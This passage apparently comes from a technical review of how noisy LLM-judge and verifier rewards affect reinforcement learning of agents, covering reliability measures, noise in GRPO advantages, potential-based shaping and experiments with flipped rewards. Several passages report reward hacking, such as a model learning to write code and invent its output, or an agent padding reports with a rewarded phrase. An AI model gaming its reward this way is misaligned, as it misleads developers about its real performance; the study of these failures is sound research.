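$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

K is the number of items, p_j is the share of answers that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The formula doesn't compare one judge or call with another, so it can't separate the judge's errors from real differences among answers and items.

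Zhu constructed short science answers with ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. The match was partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors were clustered in a way that offset their usual effect on KR-20. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how widely the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

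The error rates were more informative because they showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. A developer could also find the checklist items that cause most of the errors.

Zhu makes a similar objection to Choi and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, because marginal reliability also rises when the answers differ more. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the attempts too. This is appropriate for checking whether the judge can separate the attempts that training will compare, but it means the ratio can change even when the judge doesn't. If the agent's attempts become more alike and the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio halves. Developers should therefore record the rescoring variance and the spread of scores along with the ratio, and measure again as the agent improves.

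### Comparing the judge with experts

A judge can give the same score every time and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of answers with LLaMA-3-8B and 92.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. But the judges' scores correlated with the average score of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, while the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average.

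The essay-scoring audit by Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separates the reasons why scores differ. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance, then had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays three times each. One judge became unavailable before the English essays. For the 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the variance divides as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
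|---|---|
| Differences between essays that the judges share | 56.7% |
| Overall severity of each judge | 16.7% |
| Each judge's stable preferences for particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Severity that depends on the topic | 1.0% |

The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below. Subtracting the group mean removes this offset, unless the provider updates the judge partway through scoring a group. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, about three times the standard deviation of repeated scoring.

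Each judge's stable preferences are a bigger problem, because they count as signal when one judge rescores the same essays. For a typical judge in the audit, the signal-to-noise ratio for essays on the same topic would be about 9, but a fifth of that signal is preferences that the other judges don't share. The ratio is also high because Sunkavalli chose essays that differed widely in quality. If the essays had varied a tenth as much, the ratio would be about 0.9.

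Sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variance in repeated scoring, depending on the judge. Nine of the 12 judges met the audit's standard for repeatability with a single score, and the other three needed two. But the best judge was more accurate than a second human rater, measured against human scores, on only one of four sets of English essays.

Verdicts on agents' work show the same contrast. The judge that agreed with itself on 98.2% of customer-service attempts agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. This disagreement alone does not show whether the judge or the benchmark was wrong. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of a judge differed from each other on 3.29% of 941 decisions, and each run differed from a human about as often.

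Chen and colleagues treat agreement with experts as the real test of a reward and use the signal-to-noise ratio only as a cheap first screen, because experts cannot review every change to a prompt. When experts do score a sample, the developer should compare their scores with the average of several judge scores. Noise limits the correlation that a single score can reach:

$$\text{highest possible correlation} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}/J}}$$

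J is the number of scores averaged. With a signal of 0.5 and a rescoring variance of 1.0, a single score cannot correlate with the experts' scores above 0.58, even if the judge's expected scores are perfect. Averaging five scores raises this limit to 0.85. If the correlation stays low after averaging, the developer should look at the rubric, the judge model or the experts' agreement with one another, because noise is not the main problem.

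The comparison must also be between attempts at the same question. A judge of research reports might agree with experts overall because both give low scores on hard questions. GRPO removes differences between questions by subtracting each question's average score, so the judge is useful for training only if it agrees with experts about which of the eight reports on one question are better.

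## Calculating what judge noise does to a training update

The effect of judge noise on training depends on how the software turns scores into advantages. If the judge gives one score per attempt, noise can reverse the sign of an advantage, so the update discourages work it should encourage. If the judge scores every step, errors from several scores can add up in the credit for a single step.

### One noisy score per attempt

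Zheng and colleagues, who measured how judges of travel plans react to rewording, also calculated how often the sign comes out wrong. They write the judge's score for attempt j as

$$\hat R_j = R_j + \xi_j$$

where R_j is the attempt's true quality and ξ_j is the judge's error. The calculation assumes that the errors average zero, are independent between attempts, follow a normal distribution and have the same variance σ² for every attempt. A normal distribution suits scores on a scale. Pass-or-fail verdicts need a separate treatment based on the rates of false passes and false failures, such as the one in *Rate or Fate?* (2026).

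GRPO compares each score with the group mean, which contains noise too. The gap it uses is therefore

$$\hat\Delta_j = \Delta_j + (\xi_j - \bar\xi)$$

where Δ_j is the true gap from the mean and ξ̄ is the average error in the group. The attempt's own error makes up 1/G of that average, so subtracting the mean removes a little of it and adds a little of every other attempt's error. The variance of the noise in the gap is

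$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)^2\sigma^2 + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\sigma^2 = \sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)$$

or 7/8 of σ² in a group of 8. The advantage has the right sign unless this noise outweighs the true gap in the opposite direction. For an attempt whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability of the right sign is

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

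Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With an SNR of 0.5 and groups of 8, this gives Φ(0.756), or about 78%. The update would push the other 22% or so of such attempts in the wrong direction.

The probability is lower for attempts closer to the mean, and falls to 65% at half a standard deviation. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, the average probability over all attempts is ½ + arctan(√SNR)/π, regardless of group size.

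| Signal-to-noise ratio | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Right sign, average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 75% |
| 2 | 93% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 85% |

Larger groups don't improve these figures, because a steadier mean doesn't reduce the error in each attempt's own score. With 64 attempts and a ratio of 0.5, the first probability is 76%. Larger groups help only by giving the update more attempts to average over.

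Because of that averaging, training can still work when many advantages have the wrong sign. Before any division by the standard deviation, the judge's errors average zero, so they add variance to the update without changing its expected direction. With a signal variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1.0, the variance of the advantages is three times what it would be without noise. The agent then needs roughly three times as many attempts for an equally precise update, assuming the errors are unrelated to the gradients they multiply.

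Zheng and colleagues consider their formula a best case, because real judges also have systematic biases and most attempts lie within one standard deviation of the mean. They add that a judge's errors are often correlated among attempts at the same question. An error shared by all eight attempts cancels out, but an error shared by only some of them, such as those written in the same style, does not.

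In their measurements, rewording medium- and high-quality plans for eight travelers produced an average variance of 1.10 in the plans' scores on a scale from 1 to 10. At that variance, the true scores of the plans in a group would need a standard deviation of about 1.05 points for a ratio of 1, and 2.1 points for a ratio of 4.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division in GRPO gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1, whether the scores differ because of quality or noise. Suppose the same judge scores attempts at two questions. The attempts at the first question differ clearly in quality, and the attempts at the second are nearly equal.

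| | Clear differences | Nearly equal attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| Variance of judge noise | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Noise as a share of the variance | 20% | 96% |
| Standard deviation of advantages after division | 1 | 1 |

The division multiplies the judge's errors by 4.5 on the first question and by 9.8 on the second. It gives both questions equal influence on the update, although the second contributes almost nothing but noise. Without the division, the second question's advantages would be less than half as large as the first's.

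An exact-match reward avoids this problem because eight equally good answers get equal rewards and drop out of the update. A noisy judge almost never gives eight equal scores, so these groups stay in the update. As the agent improves and its attempts become more alike, more groups resemble the second question.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the division for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* and found that quality improved. They trained chat models with scores from a reward model, so their result shows the effect for scores on a scale but not specifically for prompted judges of agents. A developer who uses the division to balance different types of task, as Chen and colleagues do, could instead divide by one standard deviation per type, calculated over many groups. This would put the tasks on a common scale without enlarging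 the noise in groups of nearly equal attempts.

### How noise builds up over the steps

With step scores, training usually credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones. This has less variance than crediting it with the total, as Jang explains, but every later score still adds its own error.

The judge's score for step k of attempt i can be written as

$$s_{ik} = q_{ik} + e_{ik} + d_i$$

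Here q_ik is the step's true quality. The error e_ik is independent from step to step and has variance σ². The shift d_i is the same for every step of the attempt and varies between attempts with variance τ². This could happen when a single judge call scores all the steps and applies the rubric more strictly than usual.

Over T steps, the variances of the independent errors add up to Tσ². The shift enters the sum T times with the same sign, so it contributes T × d_i, which has a variance of T²τ². The total noise in the credit for the first step is

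$$T\sigma^2 + T^2\tau^2$$

With T = 10, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, this is 10 + 10 = 20. The shift accounts for only a tenth as much variance as the independent error in a single score, yet it doubles the noise in the total. Later steps have fewer scores in their sums:

| Step | Scores in the sum | Independent errors | Shared shift | Total noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
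| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The average over all ten steps is 9.35. Comparing eight attempts at the same step multiplies each figure by 7/8, as before.

The true differences between steps also accumulate, so a sum of ten scores may still separate good attempts from bad ones. The sum is less useful for judging the first step, because it includes that step's quality only once, along with ten errors and the quality of nine other steps.

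A test that rescores single steps would hardly notice a shift this small, since the variance of one score rises only from 1.0 to 1.1. The developer can measure it by rescoring all the steps of an attempt several times, using the same arrangement of judge calls as in training, and comparing the variance of the totals with the average variance of the single scores:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{V_{\text{total}} - T\,V_{\text{step}}}{T(T-1)}$$

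In the example, this gives (20 − 10 × 1.1)/90 = 0.1. If the shift is large, the developer could score each step in a separate call, which removes any strictness that comes from the call itself but not a shift caused by the attempt's writing style.

### Which errors cancel

Some inconsistencies do no harm. Suppose the judge takes 0.1 off every score after step 5. If all eight attempts have 10 steps, each total and the group mean fall by 0.5, so the advantages don't change.

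This relies on comparing steps at the same position in each attempt. *DeepSeekMath* instead normalizes the step rewards of the whole group together, so late steps would get lower advantages in every attempt. When all attempts have the same length, this shift averages out, but it makes the updates more variable.

Even the consistent errors no longer cancel when attempts differ in length. The judge that deducts 0.1 for each step after step 5 takes 0.5 from a 10-step attempt and 0.2 from a 7-step attempt, so the shorter attempt gains 0.3 on the longer one for reasons unrelated to quality. Repeated updates would teach the agent to stop early.

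The opposite happens if ordinary steps earn positive scores. At 0.5 per step, the 10-step attempt collects 5 points and the 7-step attempt 3.5, so the agent can raise its score by adding steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem with bonuses that repeat at every step. Longer attempts also have noisier totals. In the running example, the noise variance is 20 for 10 steps and 7 + 4.9 = 11.9 for 7 steps.

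### Crediting only the immediate score

The simplest way to avoid the buildup is to credit each step with only its own score. The noise variance is then σ² + τ² = 1.1 at every step, compared with 20 for the first step under the full sum. SLATE credits searches this way, and the variance reduction in its theorem comes from avoiding this buildup.

The drawback is that the agent learns nothing from later consequences. Suppose the research agent can search for a company's annual report or for a short biography of its founder. The judge scores the search for the report higher because it is specific and clearly relevant, but the report runs to 300 pages and the agent usually misreads it four steps later. A full sum of the scores would include the low score for the misreading, but the immediate score leaves it out and so keeps favoring the report, however many attempts the agent makes.

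Discounting is a compromise. If each later score counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it, the noise in the first step's credit falls from 20 to 4.7, with 2.7 from the independent errors and 2.0 from the shared shift. At this discount, a misreading four steps later counts for 41% of its full value.

### Rewarding changes in a state's score

Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a well-known case. In 1998, researchers training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on every lap.

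Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prevent this by rewarding changes in a state's score. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number u(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. (Papers usually write the potential as Φ, which here stands for the normal distribution function.) The extra reward for a step is

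$$F_t = \gamma\, u(s_{t+1}) - u(s_t)$$

where γ is the discount. Riding toward the goal raises the potential and earns a reward, and riding away takes it back.

For the research agent, a judge could rate from 0 to 1 how close the collected evidence comes to answering the question. Suppose there is no discount and the judge gives scores of 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the agent finds a useful document, 0.4 after it follows a misleading page, and 0.9 just before it answers. The developer sets the potential to 0 once the attempt ends. The extra rewards are +0.3, −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2.

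Every intermediate score enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[u(s_{t+1}) - u(s_t)\big] = u(s_T) - u(s_0)$$

With u(s_T) = 0, only the starting score remains, and it is the same for every attempt at the question. If a correct answer earns 1, every successful attempt totals 0.8 and every failed one totals −0.2, regardless of the route or number of steps the agent took.

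Klassen's version of the proof shows that, for any policy, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, u(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

#### Conditions on the guarantee

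*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) stresses that the final potential must be zero when attempts end after a finite number of steps. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that under this condition shaping changes the expected total reward only by a constant. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they do not test whether shaping speeds up learning.

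Without the condition, the judge's score for the finished response stays in the reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses shaping in GRPO with a potential of zero for the question and a nonzero potential for the finished response. The differences add up to the response's final score, which varies between responses, so the standard guarantee does not cover this reward, and it has the same weaknesses as any judged outcome reward.

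In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to a language model that scores progress toward subgoals. They conclude that wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal. In a three-state problem, they compared four policies under four sets of potentials, including a set with values up to 20 times as large as the task's reward. The same policy was best under all four sets.

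However, the scores in their formula don't cancel when the subgoal changes. The formula scores the state at the end of a step against the old subgoal, then scores that same state against the new subgoal at the start of the next step. If an agent's score rises from 0 to 1 on the first subgoal and the second starts at 0, the agent keeps the +1. A policy could therefore earn more reward by working through extra subgoals. Scoring the state against the new subgoal both times would make the scores cancel again.

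Potentials may also change as the developer updates the judge. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping them fixed, because the classical guarantee no longer applies directly if they change along with the policy. Müller and Kudenko cite a later proof that the guarantee still holds under such changes. The telescoping sum shows that this works when each visit to a state has a single score, used both at the end of one step and at the start of the next, and attempts at the same question have the same starting score.

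Even a valid guarantee applies only to the best possible policy. Müller and Kudenko use a small model to compare images of robot tasks and accept its mistakes, arguing that these only reduce how much the model speeds up learning. But when a run has a fixed budget, slower learning still means a weaker agent at the end.

#### How much noise shaping adds

The telescoping also removes most of the judge's noise from the summed reward, provided the software stores each state's score and reuses it. If the judge overrates the state after step 4 by 0.3, the reward for step 4 is 0.3 too high and the reward for step 5 is 0.3 too low, so the error cancels. Only the errors in the first and last scores remain, with a total variance of 2σ² however long the attempt is. Fixing the final potential at zero removes one of these errors and leaves σ².

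The result changes if the software asks the judge for two new scores at every step. Each difference then contains two independent errors that nothing later cancels, and the variance grows to 2Tσ². The table compares the noise in the first step's credit with σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, when the judge scores both the first and the last state:

| Steps | Sum of step scores | State differences, new scores each time | State differences, scores reused |
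|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 300 | 100 | 2 |

If a shift in the judge's scores is the same for every state in an attempt, it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so τ² adds nothing to the last two columns. If the final potential is fixed at zero, the shift in the starting score doesn't cancel, and it adds τ². Reusing scores also saves money, because a 10-step attempt needs 11 judge calls instead of 20.

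The drawback of this low-noise method is that the judge's reaction to an action can cancel out. When the software credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward and the final potential is zero, the step's credit is the outcome minus u(s_t), the judge's score for the state before the agent acted. Shaping then acts as a baseline, much like a critic's prediction. In plain GRPO, which gives every step the total for the attempt, shaping has no effect because subtracting the group mean removes the starting score.

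To get local feedback from the judge, the developer has to weight nearby rewards more than distant ones, for instance by crediting each step with only its own change in potential. If the potential equaled the true chance of success, this change would be the step's advantage, which includes its later consequences. With a real judge, the credit contains two errors whose combined variance is 2σ², and the guarantee no longer holds because it applies only to the full sum of rewards.

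In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested such differences in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. They trained a scoring model on a language model's rankings of consecutive states, then compared rewarding the change in score with rewarding the score itself. If the language model prefers each of two states half the time, training gives both the same score, so the reward for moving between them is zero. Agents rewarded for the change in score learned faster or reached higher returns in most of the grid-world comparisons.

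When Lin and colleagues queried weaker language models only once per pair, both methods failed on the grid worlds with locked doors. On one robot task, weaker models also did better with direct scores. The agents got no separate reward for completing the task, and Müller and Kudenko point out that the method is not covered by the guarantee and can learn suboptimal policies.

### When noisy step scores beat a clean outcome

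Consider again the research agent's choice at step 3 between a general index and a specialist one. Choosing the specialist index raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, and detecting this from outcomes takes about 1,570 attempts per option. Suppose a judge scores the specialist search 0.30 higher on average, with the same noise as before (σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1), and that real differences in quality between steps add a variance of 0.4 per step. The same formula for comparing two averages gives, for each option,

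$$n \approx 15.7 \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{effect}^2}$$

| Credit for step 3 | Variance | Effect | Attempts per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1,570 |
| Immediate step score | 1.5 | 0.30 | 260 |
| Sum of scores for steps 3 to 10 | 17.6 | 0.30 | 3,070 |

The immediate score is far noisier than the outcome but needs only a sixth as many attempts, because the choice of index affects it much more. Adding up the scores loses this advantage and needs more attempts than using the outcome alone. The sum would match the outcome if the specialist index also improved later steps enough to raise the total effect to 0.42, and it would match the immediate score at 1.03.

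The judge helps most when successes are rare. If the specialist index raised the chance of success from 1.0% to 1.1%, detecting the difference from outcomes would take about 163,000 attempts per option, while detecting it from the judge's scores would still take 260. But if the judge wrongly favored the general index by 0.30, those 260 attempts would give equally strong evidence for the worse index, and training would quickly teach the agent to choose it.

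## Judging how much noise training can bear

Researchers can calculate how much a judge's errors slow learning on average, but they have to run training to find out how good the agent ends up. They have mostly done this with pass-or-fail verdicts, either deliberately flipping correct verdicts or replacing an accurate checker with a weaker one. They then test the trained model with the accurate checker. Papers call the program or model that gives the verdict a verifier.

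A false positive is a pass for a bad attempt, and a false negative is a fail for a good one. Most of the experiments bear on a formula that combines the rates of the two errors:

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

Suppose a judge passes 30% of bad reports and fails 20% of good ones. Good reports get an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.3, so the difference between them, J, is 0.5 instead of 1. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.3 common to both, leaving the learning signal scaled by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the signal's size again but not its sign.

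### Flipping verdicts at random

*Rate or Fate?* derives how GRPO should behave when the errors are random. If J is above zero, the share of bad answers shrinks toward zero, and noise only slows this down. At J = 0.5, training should need about twice as many updates as it would without noise. If J is zero, the updates have no average direction and the model drifts. If J is below zero, the share of correct answers shrinks toward zero instead.

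The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

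Learning changed direction at the boundary the formula predicts. However, the runs lasted only two passes through the data, and the noisy ones were still behind at the end, so the results don't show that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more computation closes the gap. They trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, increasing the number of attempts per question, and the gap persisted. The theory itself makes an exception for training that penalizes drift from the starting model, where the penalty balances the weakened signal at a lower accuracy however long the run.

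At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. A likely reason is that correct programs were rare. If s is the true success rate, the verifier passes a share q = FPR + J × s of all attempts, and detecting a small improvement in s takes more attempts than with perfect verdicts by a factor of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\, s(1-s)}$$

| True success rate | 5% false positives only | 5% false negatives only |
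|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 1.06 times | 1.5 times |

J is 0.95 throughout the table. But when only 1% of attempts succeed, a 5% false-positive rate means that about five in six of the attempts the judge passes are failures. An agent with sparse rewards therefore needs a judge that rarely passes failed attempts, even if it also rejects some successful ones.

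### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes their effect on the average reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}$$

For the judge from the first example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a fail becomes −0.6. Good reports then average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same averages that perfect verdicts would give.

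This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect verdicts would have. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which mainly gives the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

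El Mansouri and colleagues used trained reward models as verifiers, converting their scores into passes and fails. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted each verifier's mistakes. One verifier passed only 2% of corrupted mathematics answers but failed 39% of correct ones. With this verifier, the correction raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in mathematics. The largest gain in code was from 9.0% to 10.5%, with a verifier that passed 53% of corrupted programs.

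Some of these differences may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried rescaling the rewards while keeping the ordinary division, which should give the same advantages as no correction. With one reward model, that run scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run 76.5%. If two equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, gains of two or three points need repeated runs to confirm them.

Checkers often reject correct answers and accept wrong ones at very different rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes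 corrections designed for this difference.

One of Cai and colleagues' corrections rescales the reward using both of the checker's error rates. The other adjusts the update and needs only the false-negative rate. The software can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model for a second opinion. When the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, this second method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also hurt skills outside the training task, lowering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

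### Errors that a whole group shares

Does it matter whether errors strike attempts one at a time or all together? Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each group had 16 attempts. They flipped test results with probability p in four ways:

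- each result separately
- all three results of one attempt
- the results of one test for every attempt in the group
- every result in the group

The flips were redrawn each time a problem came up, so no error was permanent. The most extensive test used whole-group flips, with three to six runs per setting. The table gives the average of two late evaluations.

| Share of groups flipped | Reward on validation problems | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
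|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At every tested noise rate up to 20%, the average stayed within 1 point of clean training, but the intervals are also consistent with a loss of about 3 points or more. The intervals don't include the uncertainty from having only 90 validation problems.

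A short calculation explains why training survived so much noise. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r. Every difference from the mean then changes sign, and the standard deviation stays the same. In a group with two successes among eight attempts, the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 become −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

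At p = 0.10, the successes still get +1.39 on average and the failures −0.46. Since both error rates equal p, the factor 1 − 2p is J. The result holds only until the limit on update size takes effect. It also leaves out a penalty for responses without a code block, which Plesner and colleagues never flipped. That penalty gave the model something to learn even at 50% noise, and part of the improvement in all the runs may be better formatting.

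At the same error rate, flipping attempts separately did more harm than flipping whole groups. With 10% noise, the best reward was 0.864 with separate flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The order was the same for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, with 0.866 for separate flips and 0.900 for group flips. Most settings with separate flips had only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

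It makes sense that separate errors do more harm than flipping a whole group, because they change the ranking within the group and create false differences between attempts. If all eight attempts fail, flipping the whole group gives eight equal passes and no update. Flipping each attempt separately with probability 0.10 gives at least one false pass in 57% of such groups. A judge that scores attempts in separate calls makes separate errors, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate from a judge.

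Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as verifier, the best reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best reward was 0.704, and the reward fell to 0.652 by the end while the scores given by the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers passed more than 90% of correct results, but a smaller share of the results that the 4B model passed were correct. Each verifier had only one run and judged code from a different policy, so the comparison can't show which property of the small model caused the worse result.

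### Where noise did lasting harm

The most surprising evidence that training tolerates noise comes from a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, as recounted by Gupta and Joshi. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, meaning they carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something else in the training. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

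The original explanation was that limiting update size favors what the model already tends to do, which for this model was reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to benchmark problems in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the text for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by tracing the effect to memorization shortcuts inside the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees because it finds gains in other model families too. It argues that random rewards mostly change how varied the model's outputs are. The dispute remains open, but a developer can guard against misleading gains by training a control model on random rewards and testing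 on problems newer than the model.

Shao and colleagues had also trained on a dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found large gains. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked this dataset and found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were correct. They removed these and trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even with 10% wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

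When half the reference answers were wrong, none of five improved training algorithms repaired the damage, including Cai and colleagues' correction with the true error rates. The formula for J suggests why. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, correct attempts always fail and only wrong attempts that match it pass, so J is zero or negative for that problem. J is 1 for a problem with a correct reference, but a correction that uses the average error rates treats both problems alike. The model had also produced the wrong reference answers itself, so it earned high rewards for repeating its own mistakes.

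### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the errors are random or systematic, because a model can learn to cause or avoid only the systematic ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic reward errors on sums with decimals, where they could control every error. Moderate random noise mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to use another format. Marking any answer that contained the word "Certainly" as correct limited accuracy to 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. Doing the same for "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and make up the output.

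The initial error rate doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose a judge passes every report that contains the phrase "verified against multiple sources", and 1% of bad reports contain it. J starts at 0.99 if the judge makes no other errors. Once the agent uses the phrase in every report, all reports pass and J falls to zero. Not every systematic error has this effect, though. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

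Noise tolerance also varies by model family, but not consistently. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flipping, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. El Mansouri and colleagues instead found that Qwen was more sensitive to noise. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 39.5% on mathematics problems, while Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 52.8% to 51.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's tolerance applies to another. Published results help little, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

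The training setup explains some of the remaining differences. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a drift penalty and no limit on update size. Restoring the limit in a short test raised the result under noise by about 6 points. *Rate or Fate?* used no drift penalty, so its prediction of full recovery doesn't apply to their runs.

### From single answers to agents

Almost all of these experiments train a model to write a single answer. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of the graders for agent tasks but no studies of how grader errors affect an agent's training. RAGEN-2 adds noise to the environment instead of to the grader's verdicts.

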